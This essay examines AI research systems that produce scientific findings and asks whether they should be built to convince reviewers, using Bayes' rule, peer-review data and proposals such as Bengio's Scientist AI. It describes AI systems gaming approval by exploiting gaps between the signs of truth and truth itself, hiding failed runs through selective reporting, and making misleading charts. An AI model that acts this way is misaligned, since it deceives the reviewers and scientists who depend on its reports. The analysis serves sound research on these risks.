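# AI systems in scientific discovery: persuasion, epistemic risk and human verification

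## How scientific findings are accepted and what it means to convince a reviewer

An AI research system carries out one or more stages of scientific research and chooses its own next steps within them. Such systems now propose hypotheses, write and run the code for experiments, analyse results, draft papers and prove theorems. The end product is a finding, a claim about the world or about mathematics that the system, or the person running it, presents as established. The reviewer is whoever has to decide whether to believe the finding, for example a referee for a journal or an engineer who wants to build on the result.

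Reviewers can rarely see directly whether a finding is true. They judge it from a paper and its argument, sometimes with code and data attached. How strongly their acceptance supports the finding depends on what persuaded them. Acceptance by a reviewer who reran the experiment is better evidence than acceptance by one who liked the writing.

### From idea to paper

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) sets a fairly low bar for autonomy. A system built on a large language model qualifies if it, rather than a human, selects the next action within at least one stage of research, so a chatbot that someone prompts at every step does not qualify.

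The AI Scientist, developed by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several university partners, covers the whole research process. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, divide its work into four phases. First, it generates research directions within a field of machine learning that the user names, writes an experimental plan for each, and searches the literature to discard ideas too close to published work. It then writes code, runs the experiments and takes notes on each result in the style of a laboratory journal. In its more open-ended mode, it runs this second phase as a tree search, trying many versions of the code and carrying the best-performing one forward, from a first working baseline through tuning and the main experiments to ablations, which remove one component of a method to measure its contribution. In the third phase, it writes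 the paper by filling in a conference template section by section, and it spends 20 rounds looking for papers to cite. Finally, an AI reviewer grades the manuscript by producing five separate reviews, after which the model acts as the area chair, the official who turns a set of reviews into a decision.

With the organisers' consent, the team also submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the team then withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, and people on the team had picked out the most promising outputs at each stage. The team itself judged that only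 one of the three papers met the workshop's standard and that none met the main conference's.

Some newer systems put a reviewer inside the production process. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google that repeats one loop at almost every stage. One agent (a language model that uses tools and acts in steps) produces a candidate, and a critic agent accepts it, rejects it or returns it with comments. The early critics check whether an idea is new and whether it beats the best existing method on benchmark data. The last ones check whether the draft's review score is high enough and whether the manuscript meets the standard of the intended conference. If the AI reviewer objects, another agent runs extra experiments to answer the objection. The system was given 107 published papers to improve on and succeeded with 86. It works towards both a method that works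 and a paper that a reviewer would accept, and progress on one does not guarantee progress on the other.

AI agents can do research without following fixed stages. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary coding agents a description of a field, access to papers and tools, and a standing instruction to make correct and useful progress, but no scientific ideas. A fresh agent reviewed every result, and the agents backed their claims with a proof or a computation where they could. Within weeks, they produced notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science.

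None of this makes a manuscript a discovery. Ding and colleagues point out that its claim may rest on a weak baseline, a run nobody can reproduce, an invented citation, or a result picked afterwards from many attempts.

### Peer review, replication and use

Findings by human scientists normally go through peer review first. A journal or conference sends the paper to a few specialists, who score it and write comments, and an editor or area chair decides whether to accept it. In most fields, the reviewers judge the written account without repeating the work. Replication comes later, if at all, when another group repeats the experiment or runs a similar one and compares the results. Use in later work is an even slower test, but one that a false finding is less likely to pass. People who build a device or a further theory on a false finding tend to run into problems, though they may take years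 to trace those problems back to it.

The sociologist Robert Merton described the goal of science as the extension of "certified knowledge", and the Cosmos Institute's *AI and the Republic of Science* lists peer review, replication, citation and debate as the ways scientists certify it. These practices differ a good deal in how directly they test whether a finding is true. Replication and use test the finding against the world. Peer review mostly tests it against an expert's judgement of a text, and relies on work the expert never sees. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that every publication system assumes the author has already checked the work and answers for it, so that the reviewer is providing a second check. The first check is missing if an AI system wrote the paper and its owner has not gone through it.

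### Relying on other people's word

Scientists mostly accept findings without having examined the evidence. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, observed that scientists do not repeat one another's experiments unless the experiment is important and something about it seems fishy. If they routinely repeated experiments, they could not get to the front of their field.

Suppose person A has evidence for a claim *p*, and person B has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*. The philosopher Hardwig argues that B's belief in *p* is then rational, even if B could neither carry out A's inquiry nor follow the evidence if A laid it out. B's reasons are about A, namely that A is competent and really conducted the inquiry. The case for *p* itself is no stronger after B hears of A's evidence, and a chain of people who each rely on the next has to end with someone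 who holds the evidence. One can object that an expert's word does raise the probability of *p*, and so is evidence in the ordinary sense. Hardwig acknowledges the dispute and rests his case on the weaker claim that B's reasons depend on A's, so that if A's reasons are bad, B has no others to rely on.

Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors on short-lived "charmed" particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups in different places then went through more than two million pictures, measured 300,000 events and isolated the 47 relevant ones. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. The experimentalists could not have revised the theory, most of the theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment. Hardwig concludes that either people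 can know things without possessing the evidence, or only the group as a whole knows them.

On this view, a layperson should usually defer to experts, but may refuse if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig thinks such suspicions matter more to outsiders than to peers, since peers can test an argument on its merits and will detect a colleague's bias.

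In *Science Without Trust*, Machery (2025) accepts that scientists depend on one another but denies that they have to trust one another. Machery says that scientists trust a colleague's report when they act on the assumption that the colleague has good reasons for it. They rely on the report when they assume only that the colleague can have good reasons and is trying to have them. A baseball manager, for example, relies on hitters who will miss more often than they hit, and a lost hiker follows uncertain directions and then also asks the next person. Reliance is justified when it rests on cues that actually indicate competence and intention.

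AI research systems make those cues harder to use. With a human author, B can consider the author's training, track record and the damage that exposure would do to their career. A careful, fluent paper used to be a cue as well, because writing one took effort and some command of the subject. A language model writes equally fluent prose around a sound analysis and an unsound one, so fluency becomes a poor proxy (an easily observed sign of quality that people use in place of truth). B can still ask for evidence that the inquiry took place as described. That evidence is in the workflow record, which consists of the code, data, logs and discarded attempts behind a result, and the random seeds (numbers that fix a program's chance choices so that someone else can repeat a run exactly).

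### Convincing and checking

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden wrote, in a passage the Cosmos Institute reprints, that the ultimate vindication of AI creativity would be a program whose new ideas at first perplexed or repelled people, but that could then persuade them of the ideas' value. This is an attractive standard, but "persuade" can mean several different things.

Persuasion in the broad sense is raising a reviewer's confidence in a finding by any method. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, use the word similarly, for any influence that aims to change a belief or behaviour, and divide it by method. Rational persuasion supplies facts and sound reasons and succeeds only if these survive the other person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting information.

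An explanation gives the reviewer the grounds for a finding in a form they can follow and test. Explanations often persuade, but they can also make a reviewer less convinced by exposing flaws in the reasoning. An author who only wanted approval might therefore do better to leave the explanation out.

Manipulation persuades a reviewer by getting around their judgement instead of informing it. Philosophers have not agreed on an exact definition, but most of the accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. The trickery account fits written papers best. Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, knowing that they are bad. Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason is too broad if taken literally. *Ethics of generative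 AI and manipulation* (2025) gives testimony as a counterexample, since people often accept what others tell them without conscious reasoning, and this is unlikely to be manipulation. A reviewer who takes an author's word for a routine measurement, for example, has not been manipulated.

Deceiving a reviewer is narrower than convincing one. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Thomas Carson loosens the last condition, requiring only that the deceiver not believe the claim is true. On his version, someone who has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces a friend that it is has deceived the friend if the bridge turns out to be dangerous. This fits a system that writes whatever reviewers approve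 of. But both versions require intention, and whether an AI system has intentions in the relevant sense is disputed. It is easier to ask whether what convinced the reviewer is relevant to the truth of the finding. A control experiment is relevant, but a confident tone or a bar chart whose axis starts at 90% is not.

Counting the tricks in a text does not measure how misled people are. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies in which 10,101 participants discussed public policy, finance or health with a model that had a hidden aim. The frequency of manipulative cues in the model's messages did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

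Verification is a test of a finding whose outcome depends on whether the finding is true. A claim can be verified without persuading anyone, and people are often persuaded without any verification. A check is independent if the system that produced the finding neither shares the check's errors nor influences them. Suppose that a system reports 94% accuracy for a new method, but its code mistakenly trained the model on the test questions. Rerunning that code will give 94% again, which confirms what the code does but does not test the finding. A second team that writes its own code from the description of the method has a fair chance of getting a much lower figure. An AI reviewer built on the same language model as the author is only partly independent, since it may overlook what the author overlooked.

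### Three hard cases

A paper can argue misleadingly for a true result. For example, a new training method may really help, but the paper supports it with a stretched chart and a comparison against a badly tuned rival. The reviewer is not deceived about the finding, but may well hold a false belief about how strong the evidence is. This is still manipulation. On Massimo Renzo's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes, one can manipulate people into doing what they have reason to do if they end up doing it for the wrong reason. The stretched chart would have worked equally well for a method that did nothing, so the reviewer was right by luck, and the next reader cannot infer anything from the approval.

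An AI system can also argue sincerely for a false result. If test questions leaked into the training data, the system may report everything it did and show no sign in its reasoning that it doubts the result. This is neither manipulation nor deception, but many philosophers use "mislead" to cover unintended cases too, and the word fits here. Hardwig grants that an expert can have good reasons to believe something false, and this is how that can happen. A method for catching lies gives no protection because the system is not lying. A full explanation helps somewhat, since a reviewer who reads how the system split its data may notice the leak. Otherwise, only verification will find it.

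An accurate paper that omits failed runs is harder to classify. Suppose a system tries 40 variants of a method, only one beats the baseline, and the paper describes only that one. Every sentence is true, and the released code reproduces every number. But one success in 40 attempts is much weaker evidence than one success in a single attempt, and readers cannot tell from the paper which occurred. Showing the favourable results of many attempts without disclosing the rest is selective reporting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can deceive by staying silent or by making true statements that imply something false. So if the author left out the 39 failures to make the method look reliable, this is deception. If nobody decided to leave them out, the paper still misleads readers. This could realistically happen with AI research systems, because a system that searches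 over many versions of an experiment and carries the best one forward will omit the failures by default unless its designers make it report the whole search.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) lists limited access to important information as one way that even purely rational persuasion, which relies on facts and sound reasons, can harm people. A reviewer would need to get that information from the workflow record or a fresh run with new seeds, and the record is often missing. Among the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

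### What acceptance is worth

The argument so far suggests that approval can become more common while becoming weaker evidence. The example below uses invented numbers and Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to show how.

Suppose reviewers receive 100 findings, of which 20 are true. They accept 80% of the true findings and 20% of the false ones, and this 20% is called the false acceptance rate. They therefore accept 16 true findings and 16 false ones, so half of what they accept is true. Now suppose the authors or AI systems learn to write more persuasively. Reviewers then accept 95% of the true findings and 60% of the false ones, although the findings themselves haven't changed.

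| | Before | With more persuasive writing |
|---|---|---|
| True findings accepted (of 20) | 16 | 19 |
| False findings accepted (of 80) | 16 | 48 |
| All findings accepted | 32 | 67 |
| Share of accepted findings that are true | 50% | 28% |

Approval has doubled, and reviewers now miss fewer true findings. But the chance that an accepted finding is true has fallen from 50% to 28%, not much better than the 20% chance before review. The systems would look much better if judged only by their acceptance rate. Experiments are needed to test whether training for approval shifts the two rates in this way.

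The general rule takes two lines. Let *p* be the share of submitted findings that are true, *a* the rate at which reviewers accept true findings, and *b* the false acceptance rate. Of all submissions, a share *pa* is both true and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)*b* is both false and accepted. Hence

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

Dividing the true accepted findings by the false accepted ones gives the odds that an accepted finding is true:

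$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{accepted})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{accepted})} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

The first factor is the odds before review, which reviewers cannot influence. Acceptance changes the odds only through the second factor, the ratio of the two rates. In the example, the odds start at 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. A ratio of 80 to 20, or 4, makes them even, while a ratio of 95 to 60, or about 1.6, raises them only to about 2 to 5.

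Stricter review does not by itself make acceptance better evidence that a finding is true. That depends on the ratio of *a*, the share of true findings accepted, to *b*, the share of false findings accepted. Reviewers who accept 40% of true findings and 10% of false ones pass half as many papers as reviewers who accept 80% and 20%, but the same share of the papers they pass is true. If *a* and *b* are equal, acceptance gives no information about whether a finding is true, however rare acceptance is. Raising *a* from 80% to its maximum of 100% improves the ratio by only a quarter, while cutting *b* from 20% to 10% doubles it. Clearer writing can make acceptance stronger evidence, but only if it raises *a* by a larger proportion than *b*. An explanation that lets reviewers spot errors could do this, though a confident tone probably could not.

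The rule applies only to acceptance. The ratio for a rejection is (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*), and in the example rejections become more reliable, since 4 of the 68 rejected findings were true before and 1 of 33 afterwards. Someone who mainly worries about losing good work might therefore prefer the persuasive regime, but someone about to build on an accepted finding should not.

Real rates are hard to find because calculating them requires knowing which findings are true. The nearest substitute is agreement with other reviewers' decisions. Yamada and colleagues compare their AI reviewer with human reviewers in a 2021 study at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference. The humans accepted 48% of the papers that counted as acceptable and 17% of the others, a ratio of about 2.8. On papers from 2025, the AI reviewer accepted 83% and 52%, a ratio of about 1.6, with margins of 7 to 10 points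 on its error rates. Both have a balanced accuracy of 66%, the average of the share of good papers accepted and the share of bad ones rejected. But acceptance by the human reviewers was considerably stronger evidence that a paper was acceptable, because the AI reviewer accepted papers much more readily. The two comparisons used different papers, and a committee's decision can be wrong, so these figures illustrate the rule more than they settle which kind of reviewer is better.

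Adding reviewers helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If two reviewers each have a ratio of 4 and their errors are unrelated, the ratios multiply to 16, and among findings that both accept, 80% are true instead of 50%. If the same misleading chart convinced both reviewers, the second acceptance adds almost no evidence.

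## Should AI research systems be built to convince people?

Developers of AI research systems have to decide what to reward them for. Reviewers' approval is a tempting target because almost every submitted paper gets a decision, while few are ever replicated. Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* that some systems already optimise for conference acceptance as a stand-in for scientific value. One could defend this on the ground that a finding is useless if nobody believes it, or object that approval stops being good evidence of scientific value once systems are optimised to win it.

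### The argument for persuasion

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A true finding helps only if people act on it.
2. People act on a finding only once it has convinced them.
3. AI research systems will increasingly produce true findings that their reviewers could not have reached and do not expect.
4. So developers should build these systems to convince their reviewers.

The usual historical example is the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis. In 1847, as Quartz recounts, he noticed that far more mothers died in the Vienna maternity ward staffed by medical students, who came straight from autopsies, than in the ward staffed by midwives. He concluded that the students carried particles from the corpses on their hands and made them wash in chlorinated lime. Deaths fell from about 10% to 1%. His superior disliked the implication that doctors were killing patients, and Semmelweis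 could not explain the mechanism because germ theory did not exist yet. He also became confrontational as colleagues ignored him, which hurt his credibility. Uppsala University's *Why did doctors refuse to wash their hands?* (2025) describes a study arguing that doctors rejected the finding because it did not fit the accepted way of thinking, not because the evidence was weak.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, cite another case. In 1982, Dan Shechtman observed a crystal pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the theory of the time ruled out. Other scientists were hostile for years, and he received the Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation. A correct theory can even start out with worse evidence than its rival. The mathematician Terence Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Terence Tao*, that Copernicus's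 model of the planets was simpler than Ptolemy's but less accurate, and that only Kepler's later work made it more accurate. Tao regards communicating a theory as part of science, and credits Darwin with doing it unusually well.

Philosophers disagree about whether a finding counts as a discovery if its author cannot get a hearing. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman discuss a "Standing Principle", which requires a discoverer to have the appropriate standing to present the finding to the relevant scientific community. That could mean being someone others rely on, taking part in the exchange of reasons, or having credentials. Duede and Friedman doubt that discovery requires standing. They suggest a variation on Semmelweis in which a complete outsider makes a finding that nobody believes, and it still seems to be a discovery. They hold that discovering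 something means revealing or bridging a gap in knowledge. Jocelyn Bell Burnell did this as a second-year doctoral student when she noticed the odd signal that turned out to be the first pulsar, although she could not explain it. Duede and Friedman concede that current AI systems typically lack standing, but regard this as a historical accident that may not last.

If Duede and Friedman are right, discovering something does not involve persuading anyone. The argument for persuasion still holds, because it concerns what happens after the discovery. Whether or not Semmelweis counted as a discoverer, mothers kept dying of childbed fever while doctors remained unconvinced. Duede and Friedman also see a purpose in expecting scientists to explain why their results matter, because this makes authors sort their own results before others spend time on them and signals where further work would be useful.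 This filter works best when people struggle to explain results they don't understand, but a language model may generate a fluent explanation regardless.

Each step of the argument is open to objection. One objection to the first premise is that some findings are useful even if no one believes them. Duede and Friedman imagine a future version of AlphaFold, the program that predicts protein structures, whose output goes straight into an automated process that designs a drug. Regulators would still have to accept the drug, but they would judge it by its trial results and could ignore the protein structure. The premise also covers only true findings. Acting on a false finding usually does harm, so the power to make people act is valuable only if it works mainly for true ones.

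The second premise overlooks that people can test a claim they don't believe. Suppose a doctor in 1848 gave Semmelweis's theory one chance in twenty of being right. If it was right, handwashing would prevent about nine deaths per 100 mothers, so the doctor should have expected it to save about one life per 220 mothers. That was a good reason to try it, since it took very little effort. Mihai (2026) reports in *AI Is Changing Science* that Nobel laureates at the 2026 Lindau meeting said something similar about AI, that trust still comes from old-fashioned testing. But most of Semmelweis's colleagues did not try handwashing, and people often refuse even an easy test of an idea they find absurd. The premise is therefore partly right, but it supports persuading people to run a test, which takes much less than persuading them that the finding is true.

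The third premise is plausible, but a reviewer cannot tell at the time which surprising findings are true. Tao tells the story of the astronomer Johann Bode, who fitted a formula to the distances of the six known planets. The formula implied a missing planet between Mars and Jupiter. Astronomers then found Uranus at about the predicted distance and Ceres in the gap. For a while, they were excited and Bode's law was better received than handwashing was, but Neptune turned out to be nowhere near where the formula put it.

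Training for approval may also make findings like Semmelweis's rarer. Bisht and colleagues argue that training on human preferences pulls a model's output towards what its raters already believe. They asked 12 leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses in two fields, and found that the answers converged in meaning. The convergence is consistent with their explanation, though models trained on similar texts might converge anyway. If they are right, a system rewarded for pleasing the Viennese doctors of 1847 would probably not have proposed handwashing.

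Finally, the premises show at most that a system needs to be *able* to convince people of true things. It does not follow that developers should reward it whenever it convinces someone.

### The argument against persuasion

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Reviewers see signs that a finding is true, such as a significant result or a careful discussion of limitations, and not its truth.
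2. A system optimised for approval will exploit any gap between those signs and the truth.
3. The gap widens as the system becomes more capable than its reviewers.
4. So approval eventually stops being evidence.

The second premise is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. If producing a convincing sign is easier than doing the work it normally indicates, rewarding approval favours producing the sign without the work, even when the system is not dishonest. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) predicts that research optimised against automated reviewers will become defensive, answering familiar objections and supplying recognisable experimental detail while avoiding questions whose importance is hard to demonstrate in advance. The paper also notes that some AI reviewers flag concerns about a submission's integrity and still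 give it a score high enough for acceptance.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) puts the incentive into a small model. A researcher divides one unit of effort between making claims that would survive careful checking and making the work look good. Let *e* be the share that goes to truth, *f*(*e*) its payoff, *q* how often decisions rest on real verification, and γ the payoff from polish when nobody verifies. The researcher gains by moving effort towards truth only as long as

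$$f'(e) > (1-q)\gamma$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that the payoff is *f*(*e*) = 2√*e*, so that *f*′(*e*) = 1/√*e*. If decisions rest on verification half the time and γ is 2, the right-hand side is 1 and all the effort goes to truth. If verification stops, the right-hand side rises to 2 and only a quarter of the effort goes to truth. The same happens if verification stays at half but a writing tool doubles γ to 4, so better writing tools can do as much damage as the loss of all checking. The model describes human authors, but a training process that rewards approval involves much the same trade-off.

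One objection to the first premise is that signs of truth vary enormously in quality. A reviewer who watches an independent laboratory reproduce an effect still sees only a sign of truth, but that sign is very hard to fake. The second premise fails wherever honest work is the easiest way to get approval. This may be common early in training, when a system's experiments are so poor that improving them wins approval more easily than anything else would. How far approval and truth differ in practice is an empirical question, which the next section covers.

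The third premise seems the most doubtful. Reviewers can use AI tools too, including systems that argue against each other in front of them. A more capable system can also make an honest case easier to check, for instance by running a hundred extra controls that no human team could manage. Greater capability widens the gap only if the system uses more of it on appearances than on evidence, which depends largely on what its developers reward.

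The conclusion is also too strong as stated. Acceptance is still weak evidence that a finding is true, as long as reviewers accept true findings more often than false ones. It could in principle become evidence against a finding, because an author who isn't constrained by the data can fit a false finding to the reviewers' tastes more closely than a true one.

### Where a decisive check exists

The argument against persuasion fails most clearly where a test can determine whether a result is good, however it is presented. Duede and Friedman describe an example from online bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few containers as possible when each item must be placed before the next is seen. A language model wrote candidate rules for choosing a container. An automatic scorer ran each rule on a set of items, discarded any rule that overfilled a container, and counted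 the containers used. The system then gave the model the best rules as examples to improve on. After about a million rounds, it had a new rule that packs tightly but avoids leaving small unusable gaps. No reviewer was involved in this process, so there was nobody to persuade. The scorer could still have contained a bug, and a good score on benchmark items does not guarantee a good result on every kind of item.

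Few sciences have such a scorer. Bisht and colleagues compare mathematics, where a proof checker accepts a proof or returns a detailed error within seconds, with the search for new battery materials, where a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for whether a material is stable. Trying to make the material can take months, and researchers must interpret the result before it counts as evidence. Optimising for a proxy can go wrong even when no human reviewer is fooled. Thais and colleagues give the example of Google DeepMind's GNoME system, which produced 2.2 million predicted crystals by optimising for theoretical stability. Materials scientists described its output as largely impossible to make and lacking in usefulness.

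In the effort model, verification is a matter of degree. Authors have more reason to care about truth in a field that replicates one paper in five than in a field that replicates none. So the case against rewarding approval is weak for formal proofs, strong for a single statistical analysis of old data, and in between for most laboratory science.

### Teaching people instead

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, propose building a "Teacher AI". The physicist Mario Krenn uses AI programs to design physics experiments, and some of the designs work on paper although his team cannot see why. A Teacher AI would explain the idea behind such a solution, whether it or another system had found it. Students could ask for clarification, and the system would produce diagrams, apply the same idea to new examples, and set exercises to track what they had understood. It would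 use the same simulators as human physicists.

Their standard for success comes from the philosopher Henk de Regt. Roughly, someone understands a phenomenon if they have a theory of it and can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. Krenn's group has one encouraging precedent in its algorithm Theseus, which represents quantum optics experiments as graphs and strips out everything unnecessary. After seeing its solution to one problem about entangling simple quantum systems, the researchers recognised the structure that made it work and extended it to more complex systems themselves.

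Teaching is a better target than approval, because a student who merely agrees will fail the exercises. But one can teach a false theory well. Generations of students learned to predict the planets' positions from Ptolemy's model, and by de Regt's standard many of them understood it. Krenn and Champion avoid this problem in their own work because tools independent of the design algorithm can verify its solutions. Teaching therefore needs to come after an independent check, or at least alongside one. Krenn and Champion also admit that their teaching test does not scale, and they know of no practical effort to build a system that teaches in this way.

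### Making findings checkable

Thais and colleagues want AI systems for science to aim for several norms. A finding should come with a chain of reasoning from evidence to claim, and it should fit existing knowledge, or the system should state where it does not. People should be able to compare the finding with nature and established results. Its stated uncertainty should be accurate, and scientists should be able to ask what drives the result and where it stops applying. A system that met all these norms would make a reviewer's job much easier.

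A fully documented experiment can still be a bad test. Ding and colleagues note that releasing code and results does not show whether the design could have proved the hypothesis wrong. If an agent changes the method, the dataset and a tuning setting at once, then credits the improvement to the method, rerunning the code would not show which change caused it. Ding and colleagues add that current agents can compute a p-value but cannot judge whether the test was appropriate, had enough data, or allowed for the number of tests tried.

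Rewarding checkability might also narrow what gets studied. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, while AI adoption shrank the range of topics by 4.63%. They attribute this narrowing to a preference for problems that are easy to measure. The analysis covered AI use in general, so it doesn't show that checkability was the cause, but rewarding a system for checkability would create the same incentive to avoid messy questions.

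### Searching for ways to be wrong

Fa and Culjak (2026) open *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* with a demonstration in which they gave two AI agents the same data from a 2017–2018 US health survey. They told one agent to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other to find no link. Both agents had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend, but they could choose whom to include, how to weight people, what to adjust for and how to construct the depression measure.

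The first agent found that each extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D was associated with a score 0.045 points lower on a standard depression questionnaire, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.023 to 0.068 points lower (p = 0.0006). The second found essentially no association (p = 0.855). The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the second agent's interval, in the same units, runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. Still, a reader who saw only one analysis would reach the conclusion that the person instructing that agent wanted.

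Fa and Culjak propose a falsification-first standard, under which every claim that agents help to produce without an experiment should come with the best attempt to refute it. The agent that wrote the analysis should also suggest rival explanations and run checks that the result would fail if it came from confounding, a skewed sample, measurement error or an arbitrary choice. Journals would require an analysis package that runs, and encourage reviewers to test the main claim with their own agents. Scientists have always known they should try to refute their own results, but they preferred to spend the time on new papers. If agents can produce analyses with almost no effort, they can also attempt these refutations with little added work.

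A system called POPPER shows that part of this is feasible. It designs a series of tests that could falsify a hypothesis and combines their results while keeping the false-positive rate under a set limit. In a comparison, it did about as well as doctoral-level bioinformaticians in a fraction of the time. But it only analyses existing databases, which Fa and Culjak consider a basic limitation. If two explanations predict the same data, reanalysing those data cannot separate them. Someone has to run an experiment for which they predict different results, and until then Fa and Culjak would treat the agent's output as a hypothesis. They expect agents that control automated laboratories to overcome this limitation eventually.

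The standard has two further problems. First, a system that chooses its own refutation attempts can choose weak ones, so a claim that "survived 50 attempts at refutation" may sound better tested than it is. Letting reviewers choose the tests helps. The second problem is harder to fix: the standard can reject true theories that are still incomplete. Copernicus's model would have failed a comparison with Ptolemy's on accuracy, and a strict application of the standard might have rejected it. Publishing failed tests along with the claim is safer than discarding every claim that fails one.

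### Bengio's Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to keep people's reactions out of training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it or pleasing people. It would consider many theories at once, assign each a probability, and answer questions by weighing them. Users could ask it to justify any part of an explanation in more detail.

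Such a system could contribute to research without pursuing goals of its own. Given some data, it would assign probabilities to the competing theories and propose experiments that should best tell them apart. Humans would run the experiments, add the results to the data and repeat the cycle. The value of an experiment *x* is the expected drop in uncertainty about which theory *T* is right:

$$\text{gain}(x) = H(T) - \mathbb{E}\left[H(T \mid \text{outcome of } x)\right]$$

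Here *H* measures uncertainty in bits, and the formula has no term for a reviewer's opinion. If two theories are equally likely and predict the same outcome, the experiment provides no information. If they make opposite predictions with certainty, it provides one bit, which is enough to decide between them.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the central component of Scientist AI, the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, where Bengio works on the idea, gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor returns 0.05. Two features of the Predictor's training matter for persuasion.

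The first is how it treats text. Ordinary language models learn to continue what people write. The Predictor's training data would instead separate direct measurements, proofs and program outputs from claims, and record each claim only as the fact that a certain person made it. The Predictor would then estimate whether the claim is true. In Semmelweis's case, the data would record the death counts as measurements and the doctors' disbelief as a fact about the doctors.

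The second is that nothing in training depends on what happens after the Predictor gives an answer. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. Most chatbots learn partly from human ratings, which reward an answer for its effect on the rater. The Predictor would learn only to fit a fixed set of data, so an answer that pleased a reviewer would get no extra reward.

The paper also proves a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor anyway, meaning one that would make some specified harm too likely even with a safety filter on its answers:

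$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

All possible Predictors can be sorted into bands by how well they fit the training target. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the most by which training can multiply that share. In an invented example, if *R*<sub>shell</sub> were one in a million and *C*<sub>bad</sub> were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities are small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and training never rewards such coordination, but they have not measured either.

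When used to judge findings, the bound leaves out honest, uncoordinated mistakes, such as a single confident error about a drug. "Honest" here means faithful to the data and the starting assumptions, both of which can be wrong. The paper lists what sorting text must achieve but gives no finished method. It also assumes, subject to testing, that the Predictor could judge truth in fields where direct measurements are rare. The Predictor might also contain knowledge that its verbal explanations leave out, a problem the paper says it only partly solves.

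Even a system that only answers questions affects what its users do. The 2025 paper acknowledges this and identifies the risk of self-fulfilling predictions, such as an election forecast that changes the result. Its main remedy is to have the system predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. A more ordinary risk is that a good Predictor could also predict which draft of a paper reviewers would accept. A company could build a program that generates 1,000 drafts and uses the Predictor to choose the most convincing one to submit. The persuasion would come from that program, even if every answer the Predictor gave was honest. The 2026 paper does not claim to make such programs safe, but it calls for any goal-directed part to be explicit and open to audit.

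The main practical objection to Scientist AI, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, used to be that people want agents and it is not one. Bengio now believes the Predictor can be turned into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics reply that the design would be less solid in practice than on paper, and that it may arrive too late to matter because the leading systems are improving fast. Thais and colleagues would add that correct predictions alone are not science, since scientists want to understand why things happen. The design also does not solve Semmelweis's problem, because a reviewer who is given a figure of 0.93 still needs a reason to believe it. A good record of predictions on questions that have since been settled would provide one.

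### Two equally accurate systems

Suppose a laboratory can use one of two AI research systems. Both are right equally often, but one is far more persuasive. Which should the laboratory choose?

A laboratory that can check every finding before acting on it should choose the persuasive AI system. False findings will fail the check, and persuasion will help the true ones spread. Semmelweis needed roughly this kind of help, because he had the mortality figures but could not get people to take them seriously.

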